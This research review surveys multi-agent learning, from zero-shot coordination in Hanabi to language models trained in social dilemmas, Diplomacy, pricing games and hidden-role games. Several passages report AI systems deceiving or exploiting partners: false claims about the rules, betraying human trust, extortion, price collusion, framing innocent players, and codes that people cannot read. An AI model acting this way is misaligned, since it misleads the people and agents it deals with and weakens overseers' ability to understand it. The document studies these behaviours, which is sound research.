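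Two agents that always train together can give hints a private meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means "play the first card from the left." The rule is short, and anyone who knows it can predict the partner's next move, but an unfamiliar partner would look at the blue cards instead.

These codes work very well until the partner changes. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents from ordinary self-play averaged 24.53 points with their own copies, but only 15.63 with agents that the same program had trained in a separate run.

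*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because agents that train together can learn to match. But separate runs can settle on different levers, so two strangers match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 points by both choosing the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out.

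### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. If J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, training maximises

the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

In the lever game, relabelling can turn any 1-point lever into any other 1-point lever, so choosing one earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling doesn't change the 0.9 lever, so choosing it earns 0.9 every time. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which ordinary self-play would never choose.

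Other-Play shuffles the colours in Hanabi during training, which breaks any code in which "blue" has a special meaning. It can't do the same with the numbers, because each stack has to start with a 1. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with Other-Play tend to name the number of a playable card to mean "play this". The partner often plays the card without knowing its colour. Other-Play therefore removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels but leaves other conventions in place, and it requires the designer to know in advance which labels are interchangeable.

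Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, the agent treats those moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content. At level 2, it interprets them as the moves of a level 1 player, and so on. Each level's conventions follow from those of the level below, so separate runs are likely to arrive at the same ones.

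*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far these agents go beyond the literal meaning of hints. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit the stacks. A player using only this information would expect the card to fail five times in eight. If such cards nearly always succeed when played, the partner's choice of hints has probably conveyed more than their literal meaning.

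Based on the literal information alone, 7.8% of plays at level 1 would be expected to fail, and 6.3% did. At level 5, the expected rate was 24.1%, but only 2.4% failed. For pairs of people on a Hanabi website, the expected rate was 31.4%, and 5.3% failed. These players probably used more conventions than casual players would, because the site's community publishes a system of them. Even so, experienced people can understand each other very well while relying heavily on what a hint implies.

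More recently, researchers have found that ordinary self-play can produce compatible agents if training discourages early commitments. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, increased a standard bonus for entropy, which rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several actions. One of their examples is a game with three actions:

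| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Choose B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Choose C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play normally settles on A or B and earns 2. Agents from two separate runs clash half the time, so they average zero when paired. A large enough entropy bonus keeps a slight preference for A over B from growing into a fixed choice, and every run comes to favour C. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, which removes the randomness that the bonus encouraged.

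Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game of this kind has a threshold for the bonus above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. Their proof assumes that the agent stores a separate set of probabilities for every possible history. The method also worked with neural networks in Hanabi, where Chirra and colleagues report an average score of 24.43 points when agents from separate runs played together. But in Yokai, a cooperative memory game, agents played very badly when the bonus was large enough to make every run agree.

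Separate runs of one program share all its code, so they may cooperate more easily than agents trained with different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, which differed in details such as the type of network and how fast it learned. Among the eleven versions that played well enough to compare, agents averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with runs of different versions. Small differences in code therefore seem unimportant, at least for this method in this game. The result may not extend to partners trained by a different method or by people.

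### Partners with human conventions

Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions human players have written down. They also tested coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Each had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, but could test it only by self-play. The finished program then played without the language model.

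| How the player was made | With its own copy | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
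| Network guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high entropy bonus made agents from separate training runs almost perfectly compatible with each other. But they scored lower than ordinary self-play agents when paired with bots trained on human games, and only slightly higher when paired with Will-Hanabi. The low scores somewhat exaggerate the misunderstanding, because Chirra and colleagues gave a team zero points if it lost all three lives. Still, an agent's success with similarly trained partners from other runs is clearly a poor guide to whether people could understand it.

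The network in the last row learned by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the moves of a program that followed the written conventions. Paired with its own kind, it scored nearly as well as the best self-play agents did with theirs, and it scored better than any of the others when paired with either kind of human-like bot. But its rules are spread across its weights, so an engineer can't read them directly, as they can with the rules in the guiding program's code.

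People may find an agent easier to work with when its hints have a consistent purpose, even if they contain less literal information. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between people and three hand-written agents. One, called Outer, gave informative hints. The other two, Intentional and Full, chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across a person's hand (39% per hint, compared with about 36% for each of the others). But 34.4% of people's plays failed with Outer, against 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full.

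The literal risk of the cards people chose was similar with all three agents, so cautious play doesn't explain the difference. But Intentional and Full also pointed to playable cards more often. A person could have benefited by playing whatever card the agent had just pointed out, without thinking about its intentions.

### Invented signals and human words

Hanabi allows only a few kinds of hint, while agents that can send any message have far more ways to develop a private code. Their messages are often lists of numbers, and training adjusts the sender and receiver together until the numbers lead to useful actions. Nothing in that process requires the numbers to mean the same thing in two different teams or to be understandable to a person.

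*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) compares a small language designed by people with codes that agents invent themselves. In one task, four agents search a grid for two prey, and each agent sees only the squares around it. The researchers wrote a simple program that supplied correct descriptions, such as the direction in which an agent could see prey. The agents learned to produce and understand these descriptions while learning to hunt.

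Agents trained with the human-designed language outperformed all the others on five tasks, including hunting, foraging and finding landmarks. They also learned faster on three of those tasks. Their messages averaged 1.19 words or symbols, whereas messages in the invented codes used two or four decimal numbers.

Toquebiau and colleagues then mixed agents from separately trained teams in the hunting task. They ran 25,000 games for each combination, from four original teammates to four agents from different teams. Agents with invented codes became clearly less successful as the teams became more mixed. Agents with the human-designed language lost less and remained the most successful in every combination. Agents that couldn't communicate were almost unaffected, although they were less successful to begin with.

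One of the invented-code methods trained its numerical messages to resemble representations of the human descriptions, but its agents lost about as much in mixed teams as those with unrestricted codes. A loose connection to human language was therefore not enough to make the messages work with new partners. Agents that used the words themselves also responded to people. When the researchers inserted a message saying that prey was to the north, the agents moved north more often than without one. The effect was less clear for "west", partly because these agents already tended to move that way.

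Using human words made the agents' messages readable and helped with new partners, but the comparison overstates what readability alone contributes. Some of the improvement in performance came from the descriptions also teaching the agents which parts of their surroundings mattered. Agents that learned the language but could not send messages still did better than agents with neither language nor communication.

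A readable message also reveals only part of a policy. Someone who reads "prey north" learns what the sender reports seeing, but not how it will respond if its teammates ignore the message. All five tasks were fully cooperative, so the agents had no reason to mislead in clear words.

### Learners facing a predictive algorithm

Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023), in *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, rewarded learners for coordinating with one another while avoiding prediction. They placed 40 learners on a random network with an average of about four neighbours each. In every round, each learner chose one of four colours and earned a point if its choice differed from all its neighbours' choices. A predictive algorithm earned a point for each choice it guessed correctly. Each side also lost reward when the other gained.

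Every learner had its own neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. Brinkmann and colleagues compared several kinds of predictor. A personal predictor used a separate network for each learner, while a shared predictor used copies of one network trained on all the learners. A global predictor used a single network that received every learner's choices at once. As a control, they used a predictor that made random predictions.

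Each learner's complexity score is the entropy of its choices, taken in sequences of four colours. A learner that always chose red would score zero, and one that chose at random would score about 5.5, assuming natural logarithms. The table shows averages from the end of training.

| Predictor | Learners that differed from all their neighbours | Colours predicted correctly | Entropy of colour sequences |
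|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 85% | 25% | 2.1 |
| Global | 69% | 46% | 2.7 |
| Personal | 58% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Shared | 65% | 24% | 4.3 |

The learners used more varied sequences whenever the predictor could learn. Against the shared predictor, they eventually became so hard to predict that it did no better than chance.

Entropy measures unpredictability, and even a very simple policy can be unpredictable if it chooses at random. But 65% of learners avoided matching a neighbour when playing against the shared predictor, compared with the 42% expected from random choices, so their choices must have contained patterns that helped them coordinate. The learners also came to use more similar sequences, which Brinkmann and colleagues interpret as a shared code. This fits the idea that agents can be clear to their partners while remaining opaque to a rival, although nobody decoded the patterns,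 so their complexity is unknown.

Learners facing the global predictor often found an easier way to avoid prediction. They kept one colour for all 20 rounds of an episode, then switched to another in a later episode. Someone watching a single episode would have found such a learner very predictable, but their description of it would soon have been out of date.

The size of these effects depends on the training settings. When the agents learned faster, the shared predictor no longer did worse than the others, and learners facing personal predictors became as unpredictable as those facing the shared one. The experiment is good evidence that an adversary can make learners less predictable, but weak evidence about which kind of predictor has the largest effect.

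### Teammates who show their aims

A team can benefit when one member makes its goal obvious, even if this means taking a longer route. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested this with pairs of agents. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to collect food or catch prey, and the follower had to work it out from the leader's movements.

The researchers rewarded some leaders for actions that distinguished the current goal from the alternatives. Suppose a leader going to apple A could equally well move up or right, whereas a leader going to apple B would always move right. If both goals seem equally likely at first, a follower that sees a move to the right should give A a probability of

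0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

Moving up makes it certain that the leader is going to A, so a legible leader going to A moves up. The clearer move doesn't lengthen the route here, but the clearest route may be longer when several apples are close together.

In the foraging task, the pair had to collect six items, each of which required both agents. On the three largest grids, followers of legible leaders identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner than followers of ordinary leaders. Teams with legible leaders finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes, but only about one step sooner on the other two, such as 38 steps instead of 39 on the smallest grid.

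The advantage was less consistent when the targets ran away. With two hunters and seven prey on a 10 × 10 grid, teams with legible leaders took about 90 steps to catch all the prey, compared with 113 for ordinary teams. On larger grids, both kinds of team took about the same time. Faria and colleagues suggest that ordinary leaders made up for being less clear by chasing more directly, which gave the prey less chance to group together.

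The experiment shows that signalling can take time away from a chase. It doesn't test what happens when rivals exploit the signals, because the prey fled from nearby hunters without trying to infer their plans. It also doesn't show that ordinary rewards can produce legibility, because the researchers rewarded legibility directly. The agents without that reward had trained together on the same goal, so their leaders had little reason to learn to signal it. A leader might learn to signal without a special reward if its training partners had to discover the goal.

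### Learning how others learn

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary reinforcement learners usually end up defecting against each other. Early in training, both move almost at random, and the best reply to a random player is to always defect. Both therefore learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

Opponent shaping is a kind of learning in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what its co-players learn. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early version called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two players' policies and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards, ordinary learning raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead raises

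V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the co-player would take to increase its own reward. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy that teaches the co-player something useful.

A simplified co-player shows why this can lead to cooperation. Suppose it can learn only one number, q, the probability that it cooperates in each round, and the agent returns the co-player's last move three times out of four. In a very long game with the usual payoffs, the co-player averages

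2 + 0.75q − 0.5q²,

which is highest when q = 0.75. The co-player therefore learns to cooperate in three-quarters of the rounds. The agent then averages about 2.9 points, compared with 1 point if both had learned to defect. An ordinary learner would miss this opportunity, because defecting earns more at any fixed value of q.

LOLA requires a lot of computation, and in its basic form the agent needs access to the settings of its co-player's network. A 2024 method called Advantage Alignment, by Juan Duque and colleagues, needs only an estimate of how much each action benefits the co-player. It trains the agent to favor actions that help the co-player when their past interactions have gone well for the agent, and actions that harm the co-player when they have gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to play much like Tit for Tat.

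Both methods work better when an agent can tell what its co-player is rewarded for and how the co-player learns from those rewards. An agent that misjudges the rewards could punish when it should reward. A co-player with a complicated policy could still be easy to shape if it responded predictably to rewards.

Being readable in this way can help or harm a co-player. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested agents on real people after training them on a neural network that imitated how people learned in simple games. An agent trained to maximise its own earnings built people's trust and then betrayed it. Another, trained to be fair, led people to more equal outcomes. When one side learns much better than the other, the weaker learner may have good reason to hide how it learns.

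Modelling the other side's learning also doesn't have to escalate endlessly. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that accounted for their co-player's use of LOLA, and found no significant advantage over ordinary LOLA agents. Researchers have since applied shaping to language models, but the experiments with small agents already show that shaping can reward reciprocity as well as manipulation.

### Variety and number of partners

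None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of agents. Brinkmann and colleagues used 40 learners in every condition, yet the entropy of the learners' choices ranged from 2.1 to 4.3 depending on the predictor. A large group evidently doesn't by itself move policies in one direction.

The most direct evidence on variety comes from Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks have to coordinate in a small kitchen. Chirra and colleagues compare several training methods on six kitchen layouts. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a varied population of partners. These are the average scores across the six layouts:

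| How the player was made | With its training partner or own copy | With a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |

Training with varied partners helped agents work with strangers, but they still did poorly with them, and their scores with familiar partners fell by about two-thirds. The programs GPT-6 Astra wrote did far better with strangers, even though it had received scores only from self-play. But it had been told to write a program that would work with independently made partners. When Chirra and colleagues instead told coding agents to maximise their self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that depended more heavily on familiar partners.

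The goal of training can therefore matter more than the variety of partners an agent meets. The coding agents also had advantages that the small networks lacked, including general knowledge from pretraining, which may have led them to similar solutions. At least one model, Claude Fable 5.1, created its own variety by writing alternative partners to test its program with.

This evidence suggests that the variety of an agent's partners does more than their number to make its play legible, but the case is modest. Varied partners discourage private codes because a code that only one partner understands earns less reward. Shuffled labels, a high entropy bonus and a supplied language can also discourage such codes, without a large population of partners. The partners have to include the observers who need to understand the agent, because an agent that meets many partners trained like itself may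 learn conventions that they all understand but people do not.

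## What language models do when trained or matched with one another

The language models that wrote programs for Hanabi and Overcooked had fixed weights, so those experiments showed only what the models had learned in earlier training. A tournament between finished models has the same limit, because it can change how many copies of each model take part, but only further training changes their policies. Training experiments are therefore the direct test of whether the presence of other agents makes a policy simpler or more complex.

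Language models also start with advantages over small networks. Their training data contains a great deal about cooperation, including accounts of Tit for Tat, and they can generate explanations of their choices.

### Ordinary training makes models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy in every game. The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls without talking. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they could exchange messages first.

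In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After sending one message each, both players propose how many of the ten coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Players do best together by reporting their hands honestly and giving all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, which averages 50 points each per round. But the player with the losing hand can gain 5 points by also asking for all ten, in which case the other player loses 50. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5 points each, and ordinary training led to this same average.

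Training among other agents did push behaviour towards a simple rule here, but not because partners rewarded clarity. The rule, "always ask for everything", is about as simple as a policy can be, and anyone can predict it. Like permanent defection, it ignores what the partner does.

The greedy players still told each other the truth about their hands. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partners asked for everything regardless of what they said. Messages mattered more when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. Readable and even honest messages are therefore weak evidence about a policy, since training may leave them unchanged only while they don't affect the reward.

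### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγHA₂,

where A₂ is the co-player's advantage, H is a sum of the agent's own earlier advantages that gives recent rounds more weight, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose that βγ is 1 and that cooperating costs the agent 1 point but gives the co-player 3. If the agent has recently done well and H is 1, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it has done badly and H is −1, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, so cooperation becomes less likely.

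In the prisoner's dilemma, the Qwen models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with their own copies. Without the extra term they averaged 1.0. The scores in Trust-and-Split show how they treated different partners:

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Its own kind | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained to maximise the joint total | Its own kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
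| Trained to maximise the joint total | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its own kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained to maximise the joint total | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents behaved much like Tit for Tat, but they also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When paired with one in the game with hats, books and balls, they averaged 134 points and their partner averaged 103.

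A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it, whereas the learner facing GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit that model. This is some of the best evidence that reciprocity can teach a language model to cooperate, as Axelrod's argument requires. However, the learner needed many games of training to learn this, so the experiment doesn't show that a partner could work out the rule within one game. The reciprocity also came from the altered training signal, and competition for ordinary rewards removed it.

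The results varied between runs, as one would expect if selection has no fixed direction. Two of eight Advantage Alignment runs ended up greedy. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

### Working out the partner during play

Agents can also learn to cooperate under ordinary rewards if their partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random program defined by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents were not told whom they were facing. They were small recurrent networks with 128 internal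 units, although VentureBeat described the result as a finding about language-model agents. The work is relevant to language models because they are also good at in-context learning, adapting to what they have just seen without any change in their weights.

The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the random programs, the agents ended up defecting. They also defected when the random programs stayed but the agents received either each program's five numbers or a label marking the co-player as another learner. This counts against the view that being understood always helps cooperation. But the label didn't show how the other learner would play, so the experiment didn't test what happens when learners fully understand each other.

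Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, and tested each one separately:

1. Random partners teach an agent to identify its opponent during the game and adjust its play to suit.
2. That makes the agent open to extortion. A second learner can behave in a way that makes cooperation the first agent's best reply, while keeping most of the gains for itself.
3. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces the result.

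The third step was fragile. With a standard learning algorithm, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

Two such agents might look like a pair of Tit for Tat players, but the rule behind their behaviour could be quite different. A player facing only the random programs could do very well by keeping a tally of how often the program cooperated after each of the four outcomes. If the program had cooperated three times out of four after a given outcome, the player would estimate the probability of cooperation as (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two-thirds. It would then choose the moves that scored best against its estimates. This policy can be described in a few sentences, but a game of 100 rounds allows hundreds of millions of different tallies, so an automaton with a state for each would be enormous. Whether the policy counts as simple therefore depends on whether one measures the length of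 its description or the number of states.

Nobody has shown that the trained networks follow this recipe, and it wouldn't apply to their games against other learners. But they clearly adapt to their partner, so an observer who has seen them only with each other can't assume they will cooperate with a stranger. Even early in training, they defected heavily once they had identified a program that didn't reciprocate. As with DiGiovanni's maximisers, an overseer who knew such an agent's aim would also have to work out what it had inferred to predict its behaviour.

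The policies learned in the extortion experiments also differed greatly in how regular they were. One learning algorithm found a fairly regular way to exploit an adaptive opponent. Another found an irregular way and scored about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point a player gets from mutual cooperation in this version of the game. The two algorithms faced different opponents, so the extra reward may not have come from the irregularity.

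Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get similar results by training agents with partners that have different prompts, weights or policies. Piche and colleagues tested a weaker kind of variety by letting their language models play against older copies of themselves. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the models still became greedy. Older copies of one model may be too similar, so this result doesn't rule out Meulemans's suggestion.

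### Tracking a model as it learns Diplomacy

Even a complete record of training may not explain what a model has learned. Yan, Yu and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They had 6,400 game records from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play.

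They analysed the records in two ways. First, they ran the text through another model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to separate Gemma's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. They grouped related features and looked for groups that became more or less common during training. Second, they asked language models to summarise the games and suggest what had changed. Both methods describe the trained model's text rather than its internal workings.

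In the successful run, the model increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon and used royal titles. It also began to send duplicate messages, which is easy to explain because each message in the movement phase earned a reward of 0.02. More surprisingly, it started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward and were of no use to any partner or rival. Learning to repeat messages had apparently led it to repeat diary entries too.

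The methods were good at detecting change. One feature, linked to the command that ends a phase of the game, began to differ between the successful and unsuccessful runs at step 6, before their rewards diverged at step 9. Explaining the changes was harder. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the Napoleon persona helped the model win or was a side effect. When they gave an untrained model a prompt describing ten of the discovered behaviours, its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, but because they tested all ten together, the result does not show which ones helped.

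People also found it hard to tell which explanations were useful. Three developers of the game environment rated the summaries highest for clarity and helpfulness. Yan and colleagues then asked 32 volunteers to say which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with or without one of the explanations. Seven of the 12 explanations based on grouped features improved the volunteers' accuracy, but only one of the six based on summaries did. There were only about 15 answers per explanation, and the short excerpts disadvantaged explanations about long-term strategy. Still, an explanation that seems clear to an expert may not help people recognise the behaviour it describes.

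### Strategies in tournaments

Tournaments can show whether trained models play by short, recognisable rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, six of them between two language models and ten classic strategies. Those six started with 24 players each and the seventh with 20. Successful players gained copies over five phases. The models received a history of up to 20 past rounds and the probability that the game would end after each round, and they wrote a short rationale before every move.

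Payne and Alloui-Cros summarised each model by how often it cooperated after each of the four outcomes. In this table, the percentages in brackets are the chances that a game ended after each round, and the first two rows show classic strategies for comparison:

| Player | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
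| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini (10%) | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (10%) | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (75%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (10%, mainly language models) | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

In long games, both GPT-4o mini and Gemini were closer to grim trigger than to Tit for Tat. Neither usually went back to cooperating after exploiting a partner. Claude 3 Haiku was much more forgiving and didn't closely match either classic strategy.

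These figures combine games against many opponents, so the policies may be more complex than they look. A model that cooperates 20% of the time after exploiting someone might be choosing at random in every game, or it might always cooperate with one kind of opponent and never with the others. Most of the rationales in a 10% sample mentioned the opponent's likely behaviour, which fits the second possibility better. But the two models that coded the sample disagreed about whether merely reacting to past moves counted as modelling the opponent.

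Gemini's rule also depended on the expected length of the game. When the continuation probability fell from 0.9 to 0.25, well below the 1/2 threshold for cooperation with grim trigger to be worthwhile, Gemini's overall cooperation dropped from 85% to 2%. An observer who knew the theory could have predicted that change. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated in 96% of rounds in the short games and disappeared from the population. In one rationale, it noted the 75% chance that the game would end but gave building trust as its reason for cooperating. The rationale matched the move, but that doesn't prove the stated reason caused it. Each tournament ran only once, so the survival results are less reliable than the figures for how the models played.

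Later studies give more reason to doubt that a familiar label captures a model's policy. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games. They multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't alter the strategic problem, but the models' cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions. At the smallest stakes, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. A label such as "usually reciprocates" would therefore need a list of exceptions for wording and units.

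Han and colleagues compared each player's moves with always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but they say only that a record resembles one of these rules. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, fit three of the four. They also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, which is a poor basis for reciprocity because reciprocating means responding to the partner. However, the models knew that the game would end after round 10, so in theory they had less reason to reciprocate than the models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's games.

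*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports similar classifications. GPT-4o's most common strategy, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, accounted for only 34% of its play, and unconditional cooperation for another 26%. The study also reports more defection in Arabic and Vietnamese than in other languages, and suggests that cultural patterns in the training data may be responsible. Wording is another possible cause, since Han and colleagues noticed that their Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward.

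Models may still be easier to predict as a group than people are. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that language models' strategies vary less than people's. But how much they vary depends on the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers play alike when they compete but not when they could cooperate.

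### Pricing agents that meet strangers

Pricing experiments test whether policies learned with one partner still work with another. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies pairs of sellers that set prices repeatedly. It measures collusion on a scale from 0%, where profits are at the competitive level, to 100%, where the sellers earn as much as a monopoly. The sellers first trained with one partner, then met a new one and could keep adapting for up to 10,000 rounds.

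The simplest sellers used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. They responded only to the last pair of prices. With 15 possible prices per seller, there were 225 such pairs, so an analyst could read the whole policy as a table. Sellers that had trained together could reach over 80% collusion with little or no adaptation. Without adapting, sellers that had trained separately could earn less than they would have under competitive pricing. Although the policies were small, a pair's success depended partly on habits that separately trained partners didn't share, much as in Hanabi.

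Luo and colleagues then treated the choice of starting policy and learning speed as a game itself. When the sellers had equal costs of 1, one equilibrium led to about 70% collusion and another to about 50%. Policies that unfamiliar opponents could easily exploit did better when they learned fast, while robust policies did better when they learned slowly. When one seller had lower costs than the other, collusion mostly disappeared.

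How language-model sellers adapted to a new game depended on the history they had read beforehand. Those with a more collusive history tended to keep prices high, or to raise them again after a partner undercut them. Two copies with identical weights could therefore behave differently, and an observer would need to know the history as well as the model to predict the next price.

### Whether messages stay readable

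Language models can develop a private code without training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) paired models to treat a fictional alien. One model saw the symptoms and the other knew the treatments, and every character they sent used up time. Pairs with a budget of 2,000 characters kept writing in English, but those with 150 characters and a chance to discuss their performance between rounds developed short codes that people could not understand.

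The messages' perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model trained on English, rose from about 320 to 1,700. The codes had a regular structure, and models could use them to form and understand new messages. Although the messages were opaque to people, new models learned a code by watching messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which the pair had defined it. Even weaker models that failed to invent a code could learn one this way.

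This is good evidence that pressure to be brief can make messages unreadable, but nobody rewarded the pairs for secrecy. Perplexity also overstates how hard the messages would be for an overseer to understand. Any unfamiliar abbreviation raises perplexity, but someone with access to the discussions between rounds could probably recover the definitions.

For models whose weights do change, the most detailed measurements come from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection by the majority. The model first imitated winning players, then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses. In the main experiment it controlled one player, with frozen copies as teammates and a fixed Gemma model as the opponent. The table shows how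 its speeches changed across the three training games and three new ones:

| Share of speeches | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 steps | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly copy an earlier speech | 19% | 43% | 24% |
| Are incoherent | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Majority: call for a vote | 8% | 32% | 14% |
| Minority: frame a player known to be innocent | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Minority: state a known falsehood (five games) | 13% | 8% | 7% |

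The majority side became more open in some ways. In Werewolves, for example, the player who can secretly check another's identity revealed the results more often (63%, up from 35%). The minority side shifted from lies that other players could disprove to accusations they couldn't. These speeches could all be easy to understand even as the speaker's aim became harder to detect.

Openness also seemed to transfer better than deception. Against a model not used in training, the majority side's win rate rose from 41% to 57% after 180 steps, while the minority side's stayed at 37.5%. This fits the idea that clear cooperation works with many partners, while deception has to be tailored to a particular victim. However, the experiment tested only one new opponent.

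With longer training, speech in He and colleagues' training games became more formulaic and play in new games got worse. The share of speeches that reused a template from another game rose from 9% to 18%, and the win rate on new games fell from 54% to 45% between steps 180 and 240. When one policy controlled both sides in self-play, training collapsed near step 90 and the model produced text until it hit the length limit. Language models supplied the labels for incoherence and deception, and the researchers did not ask people how easy the speeches were to understand.

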